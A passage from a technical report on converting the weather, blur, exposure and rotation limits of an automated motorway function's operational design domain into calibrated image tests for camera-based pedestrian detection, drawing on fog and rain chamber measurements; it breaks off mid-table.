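Both detectors found the dummy at a distance equal to the measured visibility, so cameras do not stop working at the MOR. Transmission alone also does not determine how hard a pedestrian is to detect. YOLO11's confidence was lower at 50 m in dry air than at 10 m in the thickest fog, presumably because a person 50 m away covers so few pixels.

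The value of 0.05 in the last row is uncertain because Fadl and colleagues measured visibility at one place in the hall, and it fluctuated as the fog moved against the cold floor and walls. They recommend averaging over at least 30 seconds. If the visibility between the camera and the dummy was really 15 m, the transmission was 0.14. Bijelic and colleagues had a less encouraging result. Their standard camera did not show the mannequins at a visibility of 30 to 40 m, which corresponds to a transmission of 0.05 to 0.11 for a mannequin at the far end of the 30 m chamber.

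In *Use and development of the PAVIN fog and rain platform*, Duthon, Bernardin and colleagues tested a commercial system with visible-light and thermal cameras in a French fog chamber. They placed a real pedestrian and an electric car 10, 17 and 25 m from the cameras, at MORs of 10, 20 and 50 m. At MORs of 10 and 20 m, the thermal cameras detected both targets better than the visible-light cameras did. In one pair of images, the pedestrian is invisible to the visible-light camera but clear in the thermal image. The targets were still wet from rain tests run just before the fog tests, which reduced their contrast with the surroundings.

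None of these chamber tests used fog as thin as the motorway function's limit, an MOR of 150 m. The French chamber can produce an MOR of up to 1,000 m, but it is only 30 m long, and transmission over that distance at the motorway limit is still 0.55. A tester can partly compensate by using denser fog at a shorter distance. A pedestrian 25 m away at an MOR of 50 m has a transmission of 0.22, close to the 0.24 for a pedestrian 72 m away at the motorway limit. But the nearer pedestrian appears nearly three times as tall in the image, so a detector that finds her in the chamber could still miss the farther one on the motorway.

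## Converting rainfall limits into rain in the image

The motorway function's other weather limit is rain of up to 10 mm/h, which is harder to convert than the fog limit. An MOR determines the transmission at every distance, but a rainfall intensity is only the depth of water that would collect on the ground in an hour. Many small drops or a few large ones can produce the same depth, and they look quite different in a camera image.

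### Rainfall bands

Khastgir suggests five rainfall bands. The last column gives the MOR at the top of each band, calculated as explained below, assuming that only falling drops obscure the view.

| Band | Rainfall intensity | MOR at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Light | under 2.5 mm/h | 4.6 km |
| Moderate | 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h | 2.3 km |
| Heavy | 7.6 to 50 mm/h | 700 m |
| Violent | 50 to 100 mm/h | 450 m |
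| Cloudburst | over 100 mm/h | – |

The bands are optional, and other organisations use the same words for different amounts. The motorway function's limit of 10 mm/h is heavy rain in Khastgir's bands, but the rainfall pages of the Malaysian state of Sarawak class 10 mm in an hour as light (iHydro Sarawak, 2026). *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one group of sensor researchers used 25 and 100 mm/h to represent moderate and heavy rain, rates that Khastgir's bands class as heavy and violent. An ODD that allows "moderate rain" is therefore hardly more useful to a tester than a fog level of 3.

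It is less certain whether the international standard, ISO 34503:2023, keeps these bands. It has a separate clause on rainfall, and a diagram of part of its taxonomy in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* shows a rain class with the figures 2.5 and 7.6 mm/h. This suggests that the standard keeps at least the two lower boundaries. The diagram provides no evidence about the upper ones, so a developer should declare the rainfall limit as a number and leave out the band's name.

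### Averaging time and area

Khastgir asks for an averaging interval and area because rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres. His examples include a rain gauge's one-minute average and the average in one pixel of a weather radar image, with the pixel size given. He warns that the rain at the vehicle's exact position can be far heavier than the stated value.

Suppose it rains at 2 mm/h for 54 minutes and at 82 mm/h for the other six. The average for the hour is 10 mm/h, which meets the motorway function's limit. During the six minutes of violent rain, a vehicle at 80 km/h would travel 8 km. Averaging over an area also hides heavy rain. If a shower of 40 mm/h covers a quarter of a radar pixel and the rest is dry, the radar value is again 10 mm/h.

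Real storms can be even more uneven. *DANRA* (2025), which reconstructs past weather over Denmark, describes a cloudburst at Gråsten in August 2007.

| Interval | Rain at Gråsten | Average intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 142 mm | 95 mm/h |
| 30 minutes | 111.3 mm | 223 mm/h |
| 10 minutes | 53 mm | 318 mm/h |

Averaged over 90 minutes, this rain did not reach the cloudburst category in Khastgir's scheme. The Danish weather service includes the interval in its definition of a cloudburst, which is more than 15 mm in 30 minutes. For similar reasons, Vermeulen (2024) analysed hourly and five-minute extremes separately for 64 South African weather stations.

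Image tests should use a short averaging interval because a camera exposure lasts only milliseconds. One minute is practical because the European rain gauge standard, *EN 17277:2019* (2019), already uses one-minute intervals. If the motorway function's limit is a one-minute average at the vehicle, the tester can stop at 10 mm/h. If it is an hourly average, the ODD includes the six minutes at 82 mm/h, so the test set should include rain at that rate.

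### From rainfall intensity to MOR

To draw rain of a given intensity, a tester first needs to know how many drops of each size are in the air. The usual starting point is a formula that the meteorologists Marshall and Palmer published in 1948:

N(D) = 8000 · exp(−4.1 · R^−0.21 · D)

R is the rainfall intensity in mm/h, D is the drop diameter in mm, and N(D) is the number of drops per cubic metre of air per millimetre of diameter. The formula gives many more large drops in heavier rain. At 10 mm/h, it gives about 250 drops wider than 1 mm in each cubic metre, of which about 20 are wider than 2 mm. At 100 mm/h, about 230 are wider than 2 mm.

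The next step is to add up the light that the drops remove. A drop has a cross-section of πD²/4 and removes about twice the light that falls on it, because it blocks or bends the light that hits it and also diffracts light that passes close by. This factor of 2 is called the extinction efficiency. Integrating over all drop sizes gives the extinction coefficient:

β = 10⁻⁶ · ∫ 2 · (πD²/4) · N(D) dD = 10⁻⁶ · 8000π / Λ³, with Λ = 4.1 · R^−0.21

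The factor of 10⁻⁶ converts square millimetres to square metres. For 10 mm/h, Λ is 2.53 per millimetre and β is 0.00156 per metre. Dividing 2.996 by β, as for fog, gives an MOR of about 1.9 km. The last column of the table below gives the transmission at 72 m, the motorway function's stopping distance from 80 km/h under the earlier braking assumptions.

| Condition | β per metre | MOR | Transmission at 72 m |
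|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, 10 mm/h | 0.0016 | 1.9 km | 0.89 |
| Rain, 50 mm/h | 0.0043 | 700 m | 0.73 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 0.0066 | 450 m | 0.62 |
| Fog at the ODD limit | 0.0200 | 150 m | 0.24 |

Rain at the motorway function's limit thus removes only about a tenth of a pedestrian's contrast at the stopping distance. If a tester adds a grey veil that halves that contrast and labels it 10 mm/h, the label is far too low, because by the formula falling drops would need an intensity of about 180 mm/h to have that effect. Hsiang and Chen paired rain of 43 to 55 mm/h with visibilities of 100 to 300 m, but falling drops alone would leave an MOR of roughly 660 to 770 m. Mist or spray could account for the difference, but then the tester has to state how much of it there is.

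In a combined test, the rain slightly reduces how much fog the tester can add. With rain of 10 mm/h in the image, the fog needs an MOR of at least 163 m to keep the combined MOR from falling below 150 m.

The calculation's accuracy depends on the assumed drop sizes. If all the drops in rain of 10 mm/h were 0.5 mm in diameter and fell at 2 m/s, the MOR would be about 360 m. It would be 1.4 km for 1 mm drops falling at 4 m/s, and 4.7 km for 2 mm drops falling at 6.5 m/s. Marshall and Palmer's formula describes average rain, and a particular shower can differ from it considerably.

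The extinction efficiency of 2 probably overstates the effect on a camera. Drops a millimetre wide diffract light by only a few hundredths of a degree, so much of this light still lands on the same pixel or one next to it. If all of it did, the efficiency would be 1 and the MOR at 10 mm/h would be nearly 4 km. A heavy veil at 10 mm/h is therefore even harder to justify.

### Streak length

The veil represents the combined effect of distant drops. Drops near the camera appear as streaks because they move during the exposure. For a drop straight ahead, the length of the streak in pixels is

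L = f · v_fall · T / d

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, v_fall is the drop's fall speed, T is the exposure time and d is the distance to the drop. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and T is 10 ms. A 2 mm drop that falls at 6.5 m/s at a distance of 5 m leaves a streak 13 pixels long and 0.4 pixels wide. At 20 m, the streak is about 3 pixels long.

The vehicle's speed v matters mainly away from the centre of the picture. If the drop is a distance x to one side of the camera's axis, the forward motion of the vehicle also shifts it sideways in the image, by approximately

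f · x · v · T / d²

At 80 km/h, a drop 5 m ahead and 2 m to the side moves 18 pixels outwards while it falls 13 pixels, leaving a strongly tilted streak about 22 pixels long. Streaks seen from a moving vehicle therefore fan out even without wind. Because the drops fall as they approach, the centre of the fan lies above the point the vehicle is driving towards, by about 290 pixels for 2 mm drops at this speed. An overlay of parallel lines suits a parked car in a crosswind better than a moving vehicle.

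The exposure time also determines how visible a streak is. The 2 mm drop in the first example passes any point in about 0.3 ms, which is 3% of the exposure, and covers less than half the width of a pixel. It contributes only about 1% of the pixel's light, so a drop much brighter than the road behind it would change the pixel by one or two levels out of 256. With a 1 ms exposure, the streak would be barely longer than a pixel, but the drop would contribute about 12% of the light.

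The camera therefore records many faint streaks. At 10 mm/h, a camera with a 1920 by 1080 pixel image has about 1,700 drops wider than 2 mm in view within 5 m, and many more smaller ones. A few hundred opaque white lines would be easier to see but would represent this rain poorly.

### Water on the glass, on the road and from other vehicles

The calculation so far covers only drops in the air. Rain also leaves water on the camera's lens or windscreen and on the road, where other vehicles throw some of it up as spray. These effects can disturb a detector more than falling drops do, and they depend only partly on rainfall intensity.

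| Effect | Influence of rainfall intensity | Influence of traffic, vehicle and road |
|---|---|---|
| Veil from falling drops | Strong, together with drop size | None |
| Streaks | Number and size of the drops | Vehicle speed, exposure time |
| Drops on the lens or windscreen | How quickly new drops arrive | Vehicle speed, camera position, coating, wiping or cleaning |
| Wiper crossing the view | Wiper speed, if it adjusts to the rain | Camera position, wiper design |
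| Spray | Depth of water on the road | Speed, type and distance of other vehicles, tyres, drainage |
| Reflections on the road | Small once the surface is wet | Road surface, drainage, lamps and low sun |

The amount of water that lands on a lens depends heavily on the vehicle's speed. At 80 km/h in rain of 10 mm/h, an upright, unprotected lens collects water at close to 50 mm/h, about five times the rate at which it reaches the road. This estimate ignores airflow around the car, which carries some of the smaller drops away. The same lens on a parked car in windless rain would get almost no drops, so tests with a stationary vehicle can miss much of the water that would land on the lens while driving.

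A drop on the glass can also stay there for many frames. For the camera in the streak example, a 3 mm drop on the windscreen 5 cm in front of it appears about 60 pixels wide and out of focus. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 72 m away is about 24 pixels tall, so one badly placed drop can blur all of her until the wiper passes. How long that takes and whether the wiper reaches the glass in front of the camera both depend on the vehicle's design.

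Spray has smaller droplets than rain, so it obscures more for the same amount of water. At 10 mm/h, each cubic metre of air holds about 0.6 g of rain. If the same water were in droplets 0.2 mm wide, the MOR would be about 325 m instead of 1.9 km. The air behind a lorry can hold more water than that, but only over part of the distance to the pedestrian, so the tester should calculate the transmission along that part. Spray can also continue after the rain has stopped.

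Khastgir lists wet roads, standing water and flooded roads separately from rainfall, so a developer can allow a wet road without allowing heavy rain. His taxonomy has no entry for drops on the lens, which is reasonable because the lens is part of the vehicle, but this affects how a tester should count failures. If the ODD allows rain of 10 mm/h, the vehicle has to cope with whatever that rain leaves on its windscreen. If the system misses a pedestrian behind a drop, the tester should count it as a system failure, even if the detector could not have seen her and the remedy is a better wiper.

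### Physics-based rendering and density sliders

A physics-based renderer carries out most of these steps for each drop. It takes the rainfall intensity as input, simulates falling drops of suitable sizes and projects every streak into the image using the camera's settings. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* used this approach to render rain of 1 to 200 mm/h, so its settings could be compared with the motorway function's limit.

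*A-BDD* (2024), which presents a set of street photographs with added weather, describes the drawbacks of one such renderer. The renderer takes a lot of computation because it projects each streak individually, and it omits the overcast sky, drops on the lens, wet surfaces and puddles. A label of 10 mm/h on its images therefore applies only to the rain in the air, and the road may still look dry.

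The *A-BDD* images include more of these effects but have no scale in mm/h. The source images are daytime photographs in fair weather, and the rain comes in several versions, each with five levels:

- streaks from a particle system
- a wet, reflective street, with drops on the lens at the top two levels
- puddles
- a combination of streaks, wet street, lens drops and fog

All four versions also make the sky overcast. Keeping the effects apart helps a tester find out which one causes a failure. But the developers chose the settings by looking at sample images, so no level corresponds to a known rainfall intensity. Between levels 3 and 4 of the wet street, drops appear on the lens, which changes the kind of disturbance as well as its strength. Still, segmentation networks did better on real photographs of rain after the developers trained them further on the transformed images.

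Ordinary overlays offer even less control. A slider for density or opacity, like the library settings that Pettersen and Zhu raised from 10% to 100%, does not account for exposure time or vehicle speed. A tester can partly calibrate such a tool by matching its veil to the calculated β and its streaks to the calculated number, length and brightness. This calibration holds for only one camera, exposure time and speed, so the tester has to repeat it when any of these changes.

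### Measured rain in test facilities

Researchers can spray water in front of real cameras instead of drawing rain into the images. They then have to measure how much rain actually falls, because the facility's setting is only a target. Xia and colleagues report calibration results from the ROADVIEW research project for the outdoor track at CARISSMA in Ingolstadt and the PAVIN chamber in France.

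| Facility | Set intensity, mm/h | Measured average, mm/h |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA, outdoor | 10, 25, 50 | 8.7, 17.4, 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17, 50, 101, 175 | 19, 39, 83, 139 |

At most settings, the actual rainfall was lighter than the nominal rate. A detector that passes at a nominal 50 mm/h on the outdoor track has passed in about 31 mm/h of actual rain.

The rain also varies from place to place. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), a dataset recorded partly on the same outdoor track, includes a map of the rain at a setting of 10 mm/h. Within about 80 m, the intensity ranged from 8 to 14 mm/h, which the paper attributes to wind. Farther away, it fell below 2 mm/h. If a pedestrian stands 100 m from the camera, almost no rain falls in the part of the view nearest the pedestrian.

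Xia and colleagues measured the rain at 45 points in an area of only 2.4 by 7.2 m and still found large differences. They propose describing a test by the rain along the path the sensor takes. At each point, they compare the sizes and speeds of the drops with those in real rain of similar intensity, drawn from about 10,000 samples. They then average the intensity along the path, giving more weight to points where the drops are realistic. Their two preferred paths had equivalent intensities of 11.54 and 8.28 mm/h, so only the second would be within the motorway function's limit. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with real drops, these paths scored only 0.43 and 0.46.

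Unrealistic drops can distort test results. Xia and colleagues cite a lidar experiment at 20 to 120 mm/h in which the number of points returned from a target fell at medium to high intensities, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed this to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and their distribution. Results may also be distorted if drops have not fallen far enough to reach their natural speed, because at half that speed the air must hold twice as much water for the same rainfall rate.

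For cameras, Fadl and colleagues recorded rain as well as fog in the indoor hall at CARISSMA. They used intensities of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 mm/h, with the same stationary targets, distances and detectors as in the fog tests. They evaluated 20 images from each recording and discarded detections with a confidence below 0.5. These are some of the results for the pedestrian dummy:

| Condition | Distance | YOLO11 confidence | DETR confidence |
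|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | no detection | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | no detection | 0.87 |

Confidence fell noticeably beyond 30 m. The choice of detector mattered a lot, since DETR still found the dummy where YOLO11 did not. "No detection" means only that the confidence was below 0.5, and YOLO11's result at 40 m in 80 mm/h rain was barely above that threshold.

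Contrast lost in the air is unlikely to explain YOLO11's failures on its own. With natural drop sizes, the transmission at 40 m in rain of 100 mm/h would be about 0.77. In fog, YOLO11 found the dummy with a confidence of 0.84 at a lower transmission of 0.55, although the dummy was only 20 m away and so larger in the image. Streaks, the small size of the dummy at 40 m and the drop sizes in the hall may all have contributed. Fadl and colleagues also photographed reflections on the wet floor and think these could reduce the confidence for other objects, such as cars.

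All five intensities are above the motorway function's limit of 10 mm/h, so the experiment does not show how the detectors perform inside its ODD. Other facilities also report settings above the limit, with 30, 50 and 80 mm/h at Jtown in Japan and a lowest calibrated setting of 17 mm/h at PAVIN. The hall in Ingolstadt also had no wind, and there was no spray because the targets were stationary and there was no traffic. Testing the motorway function at its rain limit would require gentler rain than most of these settings provide, and a moving vehicle to put a realistic amount of water on the windscreen.

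## Deriving blur, brightness and rotation limits from the camera and vehicle

The fog and rain limits both start from a number in the ODD declaration. The blur, brightness and rotation limits depend mostly on hardware, and Khastgir's taxonomy has no entry for a camera's exposure time or the stiffness of a car's suspension. The declaration still affects these limits because it restricts the speeds, curves and light levels the hardware has to handle.

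### Motion blur

A camera that turns during an exposure smears each point of the scene into a line. Near the middle of the picture, the length of this line in pixels is

L = f · ω · T

where f is the focal length in pixels, ω is the camera's angular speed in radians per second and T is the exposure time in seconds. Suppose the motorway function's camera has a focal length of 1,200 pixels and an image of 1920 by 1080. If it turns at 20° per second (0.35 radians per second) during a 10 ms exposure, the blur is about 4 pixels long. At 25 ms, it is about 10 pixels. The longer exposure is realistic at night, when Aher recorded with a shutter speed of 1/40 s.

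The focal length in pixels is the lens's focal length divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor. Published specifications can give conflicting values. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), which simulates automotive cameras, describes a 6 mm lens and a sensor with 6 µm pixels, which gives a focal length of 1,000 pixels. But it also describes the sensor as 3.85 mm wide with 1,280 pixels across. Each pixel would then be about 3 µm wide and the focal length about 2,000 pixels, which would double every blur length. A tester should take the value from a calibration of the actual camera.

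A vehicle's angular speed on a curve is its speed divided by the curve's radius, and both speed and radius can be ODD attributes. A car turning at a junction at 30 km/h on a radius of 24 m reaches 20° per second. At 80 km/h, the same rate would require a radius of 64 m and a sideways acceleration of 7.8 m/s², close to the limit of tyre grip. One of Khastgir's sample declarations allows curves with a radius of 500 m or more. On the tightest of these, a car at 80 km/h turns at 2.5° per second, and a 10 ms exposure produces half a pixel of blur.

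Bumps may matter more on a motorway. If the car's body pitches up and down 1.5 times per second, by 1° each way, its angular speed peaks at 9.4° per second, which blurs the image vertically by 2 pixels in a 10 ms exposure. To produce the 15-pixel motion blur that Lu and colleagues used in the same time, this camera would have to turn at 72° per second.

A developer can also use the formula to find the longest exposure that keeps blur within a chosen limit. One pixel of this camera covers 2.9 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), so at 20° per second the exposure must stay below 2.4 ms to keep the blur under one pixel. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) applies the same reasoning to recordings of head movement. With pixels of 2 arcminutes and an exposure of 5 ms, fewer than 35% of frames would have less than one pixel of blur. Gyroscope recordings from a test car would similarly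 show how often each blur length occurs, which a single maximum does not.

### Exposure time depends on the light

The tester cannot choose the exposure time independently of the brightness of the scene. By the usual formula for photographic light meters, an average scene needs roughly

T = 250 · N² / (E · S)

where N is the lens's f-number (its focal length divided by the diameter of its opening), E is the illuminance in lux and S is the ISO sensitivity. Aher's camera has a fixed f-number of 2.8. At ISO 100, such a camera needs about 10 ms at 2,000 lux, the lower edge of daytime in Khastgir's taxonomy, and about 0.2 ms at 100,000 lux in direct sun. A turn at 20° per second would then cause less than a tenth of a pixel of blur. If a tester adds 4 pixels of blur to a photograph with sharp sun shadows, this camera would not normally have recorded such an image.

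*A Dataset and Model for Realistic License Plate Deblurring* (2024) also attributes motion blur to the longer exposures that cameras use in low light. The researchers filmed number plates with two identical cameras, one set to an extremely short exposure and the other to a longer one, to produce pairs of sharp images and images with real motion blur. A developer could use the same setup to check whether synthetic blur looks like real blur.

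Rotation blurs near and distant objects equally, but movement through the scene blurs near objects more. For an object that moves sideways relative to the camera, the formula in *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) reduces to the one for rain streaks, with the object's sideways speed in place of the drop's fall speed. A car crossing the road 20 m ahead at 50 km/h blurs by about 8 pixels in a 10 ms exposure. The motorway vehicle's own forward motion mainly blurs nearby objects at the side of the picture. At 80 km/h, a sign 3 m to the side and 20 m ahead moves 2 pixels during the exposure, while a pedestrian 3 m to the side and 72 m ahead moves 0.15 pixels.

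A filter that smears the whole picture in one direction therefore suits a turning or pitching camera. Aher applies a straight blur along the direction of vehicle motion, but when a car drives forwards, points in the picture move outwards from the centre.

### Defocus and sharpness

A lens that is out of focus blurs the picture even when nothing moves. Optical engineers measure sharpness with the modulation transfer function (MTF), the share of a striped pattern's contrast that remains when the camera photographs it. This share depends on how fine the stripes are, which is usually stated in line pairs per millimetre on the sensor. A line pair is one dark stripe and one light one.

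Heat expands a camera's parts and shifts the point of best focus. In *Evaluation of thermally induced change in sharpness of automotive cameras*, Pandey, Unruh and colleagues (2023) simulated a production lens and checked the results on ten samples. The MTF at 60 line pairs per millimetre changed by about 10% between room temperature and 85 °C.

A tester can convert this into a filter setting. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ multiplies the contrast of stripes with ν line pairs per millimetre by

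exp(−2π²σ²ν²)

with σ in millimetres. If the 10% is a relative loss, σ is 1.2 µm, or 0.4 pixels on a sensor with 3 µm pixels. This is a mild blur. A plain averaging filter 3 pixels wide, the narrowest width in DeepTest's range, has a standard deviation of 0.8 pixels.

The same lens error does more harm on a sensor with smaller pixels. Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023) report in *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* that major suppliers have begun to specify the MTF at half-Nyquist, or one line pair for every four pixels. With 2.1 µm pixels, that is 119 line pairs per millimetre, and the Gaussian blur above would remove about a third of the contrast at that frequency.

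Ben Mrad (2025), in *Maintaining Image Quality in High-Resolution Automotive Cameras from -40°C to +105°C*, reports that the performance of an 8-megapixel camera with pixels of this size degrades rapidly at around 60–65 °C. His company has an interest in this result because it sells an autofocus system to correct the problem. However, the calculation also suggests that cameras with smaller pixels tolerate less heat.

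Even an exact MTF requirement may not predict how well a network will perform. Wolf and colleagues simulated the optical errors of many windscreens and tested two driving networks on the resulting images. The networks could perform quite differently with windscreens that had the same MTF at half-Nyquist. The Strehl ratio, which compares the area under the whole MTF curve with that of a perfect lens, predicted performance better. Defocus also affected segmentation more than astigmatism did, whose blur varies with direction.

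The shape of the blur also matters. *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (2025) criticises benchmarks for ignoring the shapes that real lenses produce. *Realistic Image Degradation with Measured PSF* (2018) proposes measuring how a real lens images a single point of light and using the resulting shape as the blur filter. The severity is then the shift in focus, Δz, which a tester can increase until the software fails.

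Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, moved the sensor of a modified automotive camera in nine steps between +30 and −50 µm from best focus and photographed people, bicycles and cars at distances from 100 m down to 2 m. To a first approximation, this shift blurs a point of light into a disc whose diameter is the shift divided by the f-number. At an f-number of 2, a shift of 50 µm gives a disc 25 µm wide, about 8 pixels on a sensor with 3 µm pixels.

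The detectors performed well up to 40 m. At 60 m, they were acceptable only when defocus was slight, and beyond that they found fewer than half of the objects. The motorway function has to detect a pedestrian at 72 m, its stopping distance from 80 km/h, so it could hardly rely on these detectors. Defocus is probably not the only reason they missed objects, since they found at most one object at 100 m, where objects appear small in any camera.

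The defocus limit for a test has to cover how focus varies between cameras, with temperature and with age. *solas 11 automotive optical simulation in computer vision* describes how manufacturing tolerances leave each camera with a slightly different focus from the one that recorded the training images. Patke and Loya simulated a windscreen bending in the heat in *Optical Performance of ADAS Camera under Thermal-Induced Structural Deformation of Windshield* and found that it can add to this difference. The developer should set the limit at the lowest sharpness the camera may have anywhere in its temperature range and service life, because a blurrier image represents a camera that no longer meets its specification.

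Khastgir lists air temperature as an optional ODD attribute, so a developer could link part of this limit to the declared ODD. However, the relevant temperature is the one inside the camera's housing, which can be much higher than the outside air temperature when the camera is behind a sunlit windscreen.

IEEE (2025), a professional association of engineers, published its standard for automotive image quality, IEEE 2020-2024, on 21 March 2025. Imatest's *IEEE 2020* lists the standard's seven performance indicators, which are flare, geometric calibration validation, noise, dynamic range, spatial frequency response (a measure of sharpness), flicker and contrast. Imatest makes camera-testing software and helped to write the standard. IEEE describes the standard as a suite of test methods, so a developer can use it to measure sharpness consistently but still has to decide how much sharpness the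 function needs.

### Stray light and exposure

Image tools often have a single brightness control, although two physical changes can brighten a picture. Light from a low sun, scattered inside the lens or by dirt on the windscreen, adds roughly the same amount of light to neighbouring pixels. A longer exposure multiplies the light in every pixel by the same factor.

Both rules, like the fog formula, apply to amounts of light. Raising stored pixel values to the power of 2.2 approximately converts them to this scale. If stray light adds 10% of the sensor's maximum, a dark pixel value of 20 rises to about 91, but a bright one of 200 rises only to about 215. DeepTest's brightness transformation would raise both by the same number. Khastgir's taxonomy includes the sun's elevation and direction, so a developer can base a limit on the camera's measured flare and the sun positions that the ODD allows.

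Photographers measure exposure changes in stops, each of which doubles or halves the light. Multiplying the light by a gain g changes the exposure by log₂(g) stops. If a tool multiplies the stored pixel values instead, the tester has to multiply log₂(g) by 2.2. The three darkening factors that Zhuo and colleagues used, 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3, correspond to losses of about 0.5, 3.6 and 3.8 stops.

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) states its darkening levels in stops. It tests how well three detectors find people in photographs from search-and-rescue drones. To darken a photograph, it converts pixel values to amounts of light, multiplies them by a gain, shifts the colours slightly towards blue, adds noise and converts the result back. The table shows the share of people found in SARD, one of the paper's two datasets.

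| Gain | Light lost | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | none | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.891 |
| 0.33 | 1.6 stops | 0.419 | 0.260 | 0.184 |
| 0.13 | 2.9 stops | 0.077 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 0.045 | 4.5 stops | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not fit these levels to real incidents, but the unit allows comparison with other cameras and conditions. They describe the darkest level as a dim dusk exposure rather than darkness. After additional training on the two milder levels, YOLOv11 found 18.8% of the people at the darkest one, so they had not vanished from the images entirely.

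To work out the scene's illuminance from a loss in stops, the tester also has to know how the camera responded.

### What automatic exposure hides

Khastgir's thresholds for day (2,000 lux) and night (1 lux) are 11 stops apart, with low ambient light in between. But the camera adjusts its exposure time and gain to keep the picture at a usable brightness, so a photograph taken at 2,000 lux does not look 11 stops brighter than one taken at 1 lux.

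Suppose the motorway function's camera has an f-number of 2.8, a maximum exposure of 10 ms to limit blur, and a maximum sensitivity of ISO 1600. By the light-meter formula, it can keep an average scene at normal brightness down to about 120 lux, and the picture darkens only below that level. For this camera, losses of 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops would correspond to roughly 40, 16 and 5.5 lux, all outside the function's daylight ODD. With a maximum exposure of 25 ms, the figures would be about 16, 6 and 2 lux, but the images would have more blur.

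Within the ODD, dimmer daylight mainly makes the picture noisier or more blurred. Light arrives as separate photons, and their number varies randomly by about the square root of the average. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons, its signal is 100 times the noise. With a sixteenth of the light and the same exposure time, it collects 625, and the signal is only 25 times the noise. The camera can amplify the signal to restore the original brightness, but this also amplifies the noise. To simulate a change from 32,000 to 2,000 lux, a tester should therefore add noise, lengthen the motion blur, or do both, and leave the average brightness roughly unchanged.

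This makes the *AegisBench* results difficult to apply to a car camera with working automatic exposure. The transformation both darkens the picture and adds noise, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani have not yet separated the two effects. They also tested YOLOv11 on 300 real night images from drones, where it found 2 of 759 people, or 4 after the additional training on darkened images. The real images show artificially lit towns rather than rescue scenes, which may explain part of the failure, but the result gives little reason to substitute synthetic darkening for night photographs.

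Sudden changes are an exception, because automatic exposure needs time to respond. If the motorway vehicle drives from 50,000 lux into the 3,000 lux shade of a wide bridge, the light drops by four stops but stays within the daylight ODD. If the camera takes 0.3 s to adjust, the vehicle travels about 7 m with images that are too dark, and the images are briefly too bright when it leaves the shade. A test that darkens or brightens the image by up to four stops would be justified for those few frames. A developer can measure the response time by switching a lamp on and off in front of the camera.

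Automatic exposure also cannot help if a scene contains a wider range of light than the sensor can record at once. The sensor in *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* has a linear dynamic range of 55 dB, so the brightest light it can record is about 560 times the faintest. White paint in 100,000 lux of sunlight can send 1,000 times as much light to the camera as a black coat in 2,000 lux of shade. The paint then clips to pure white, or the coat disappears into the noise. Many newer automotive sensors combine several exposures to cover a wider range.

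A tester cannot undo clipping in the source image. Multiplying the light in a pure white sky by 0.045 turns it a flat grey with a pixel value of about 62, but the real sky might have been bright enough to stay white at the lower exposure. Raw sensor images with few clipped pixels are therefore better sources for this transformation.

### Rotation relative to the road

Rotating an image represents a camera that leans to one side relative to the scene. The camera may sit slightly crooked in its bracket, or the car's body may tilt on its suspension.

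The developer can take the first value from the assembly tolerance and the second from measurements of the car. In an illustrative case, the camera may be misaligned by up to 1°, and the body leans by 5° for a sideways acceleration equal to gravity. On a curve of 500 m radius at 80 km/h, the sideways acceleration is about 1 m/s², and the body leans by 0.5°. In an emergency swerve at 4 m/s², it leans by 2°.

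| Situation | Mounting error | Body roll | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 1° | 0° | 1° |
| Curve of 500 m radius at 80 km/h | 1° | 0.5° | 1.5° |
| Emergency swerve | 1° | 2° | 3° |

Only the smallest of DeepTest's ten rotation settings, 3°, lies within this range. To reach the largest, 30°, the car would have to corner at nearly 6 g, but ordinary tyres slide at about 1 g. A softer suspension or a heavy, uneven load would increase the total somewhat, but not to anywhere near 30°.

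Software that measures the camera's mounting angle and corrects for it can reduce the rotation caused by mounting error. The relevant tolerance is then the error left after calibration, and geometric calibration validation is one of the indicators in the IEEE standard. Body roll remains because it changes from moment to moment.

The source image may already contain some of this rotation. A photograph taken on a curve shows the road from a leaning car, so the tester should add only the mounting error. Adding another 0.5° for body roll would count it twice.

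### Banked roads

The slope of a banked road does not add to the rotation limit, although Khastgir mentions banking and camber as possible ODD attributes. The car tilts with the surface, so the angle between the camera and the lane does not change, and the lane markings keep the same position in the picture as on a level road.

Banking can even reduce the total. If the 500 m curve slopes inwards by 5%, or about 3°, gravity supplies half of the sideways force needed at 80 km/h. The suspension then has less force to resist, so the body leans only about 0.25° relative to the road.

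The horizon, lamp posts and people standing at the roadside do tilt in the image by the slope of the road, so a pedestrian detector may have to recognise people who appear to lean by 3° on this curve. Rotating the whole image tests this poorly because it also tilts the road.

### Whether the steering stays correct

If only the camera leans, the car's position on the road doesn't change, so neither does the correct steering angle. A relation that requires the same steering output is therefore valid in principle for any amount of image rotation. But the network receives only the image, and an image from a leaning camera can look much like one from a car in the wrong part of the lane.

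If a level camera is 1.2 m above the middle of a straight lane 3.7 m wide, each lane marking is 1.85 m to the side and appears as a line sloping 57° from the vertical. Rotating the image by 3° changes the two slopes to 60° and 54°. A system that assumes an upright camera would then calculate that one marking is 2.08 m to the side and the other 1.65 m.

| Rotation | Apparent distance to the markings | Apparent distance from the lane centre |
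|---|---|---|
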